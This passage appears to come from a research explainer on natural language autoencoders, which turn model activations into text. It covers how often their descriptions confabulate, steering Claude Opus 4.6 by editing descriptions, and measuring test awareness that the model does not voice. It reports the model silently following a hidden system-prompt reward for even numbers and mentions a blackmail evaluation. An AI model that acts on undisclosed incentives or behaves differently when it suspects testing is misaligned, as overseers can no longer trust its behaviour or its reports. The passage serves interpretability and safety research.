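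A readable description can be false and still score well. Suppose one direction in the activation is positive when the model takes a prompt for a test and negative by the same amount when it doesn't, and that this direction accounts for 1% of the total variance. Suppose also that the NLA scores 0.74 when its descriptions always get this right. If they always get it wrong, the rebuilt value is off by twice its normal size. The squared error is then four times the direction's variance, or 4% of the total, so the score falls only to 0.70. A reader couldn't tell from the 0.70 alone that every description was wrong about tests.

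Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't contain. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes the output as "mostly confabulated" and proposes a different training reward, though its full paper is still in preparation.

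All these checks compare the description with the text the model was reading, so they can't measure how often an NLA is wrong about what the model suspects or plans, which is what people most want to learn from it.

### Editing a description

To test such claims, the researchers edited descriptions and used the results to steer Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the line break mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two rebuilt activations. They added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break:

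$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{original}}}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{original}}\rVert}$$

The researchers choose the steering strength, α. When α was high enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the researchers describe the steering as successful only about half the time. Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

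The steering might simply have promoted the word "mouse", which was in the edited text. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, and steered at a single token of the system prompt. The model still always answered with a number, but gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector.

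This is better evidence because the edit changed the meaning of the rule rather than naming the desired answer. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model's preference for even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. The method also tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. A researcher could write "even numbers are rewarded" and "even numbers are penalised" by hand, run both through the reconstructor and get a direction that steers the model, even if the verbalizer had written nothing about rewards.

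### Test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for test awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't put into words. They took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model judge whether the NLA description of any of them showed awareness of a test. This judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

On 10 of 16 tests, the method flagged more than 5% of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In real conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it flagged 2 of 50, both of which were about designing tests. These rates depend heavily on the rule that one qualifying description is enough to flag a response. If 0.1% of descriptions wrongly and independently mentioned a test, the method would flag about 5% of responses, and if 1% did, it would flag about 40%.

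The difference between tests and real conversations might come from their format, but not from false alarms that occur at the same rate in both. Some of the descriptions name a benchmark or its style, as in "a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). The verbalizer might recognise an exam question from the activation and infer that someone is testing the model, even if the model did not infer this. The researchers think this is less likely than it would be if the verbalizer could read the whole conversation, but they acknowledge that it could infer more than the activation contains.

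When the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from "testing", the NLA's measure moved in the expected direction on six tests. This shows that the verbalizer can detect the added direction, but it would do so whether or not the model normally believes anything about tests. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise. Rewriting the prompts gives stronger evidence because it changes only the input, but turning an exam question into a casual request also removes the exam format.

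The method also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. Even the descriptions of tokens next to such a statement didn't show awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

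### Where the interventions strengthened a label

The reward experiment gives the most specific support, because the edited description predicted a particular change in behaviour and a random vector had less effect. But it supports only one claim about one token in an artificial task. The test-recognition results for Opus 4.6 lack similar support, because the researchers didn't edit "this is a test" out of a description to see whether the model behaved worse.

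For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the comparison with random features strengthens the case for a broad label such as "fakeness, fiction or testing". It doesn't single out "testing", since steering against "Fantasy / fiction" also made the model mention tests less often. The Llama experiment shows only that the chosen directions affect the answer, because it included no random features for comparison and no questions that separate honesty from a tendency to say yes.

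These experiments relied mainly on steering, and none used an interchange intervention. Researchers could try one with the rewritten prompts for Opus 4.6. They would swap the activations along a "testing" direction between an obvious test and its realistic version, then check whether the model's behavior changes with them. Berg and colleagues do not report whether Llama's deception features are less active when the model claims to be conscious than when it denies it, so researchers could check that first.
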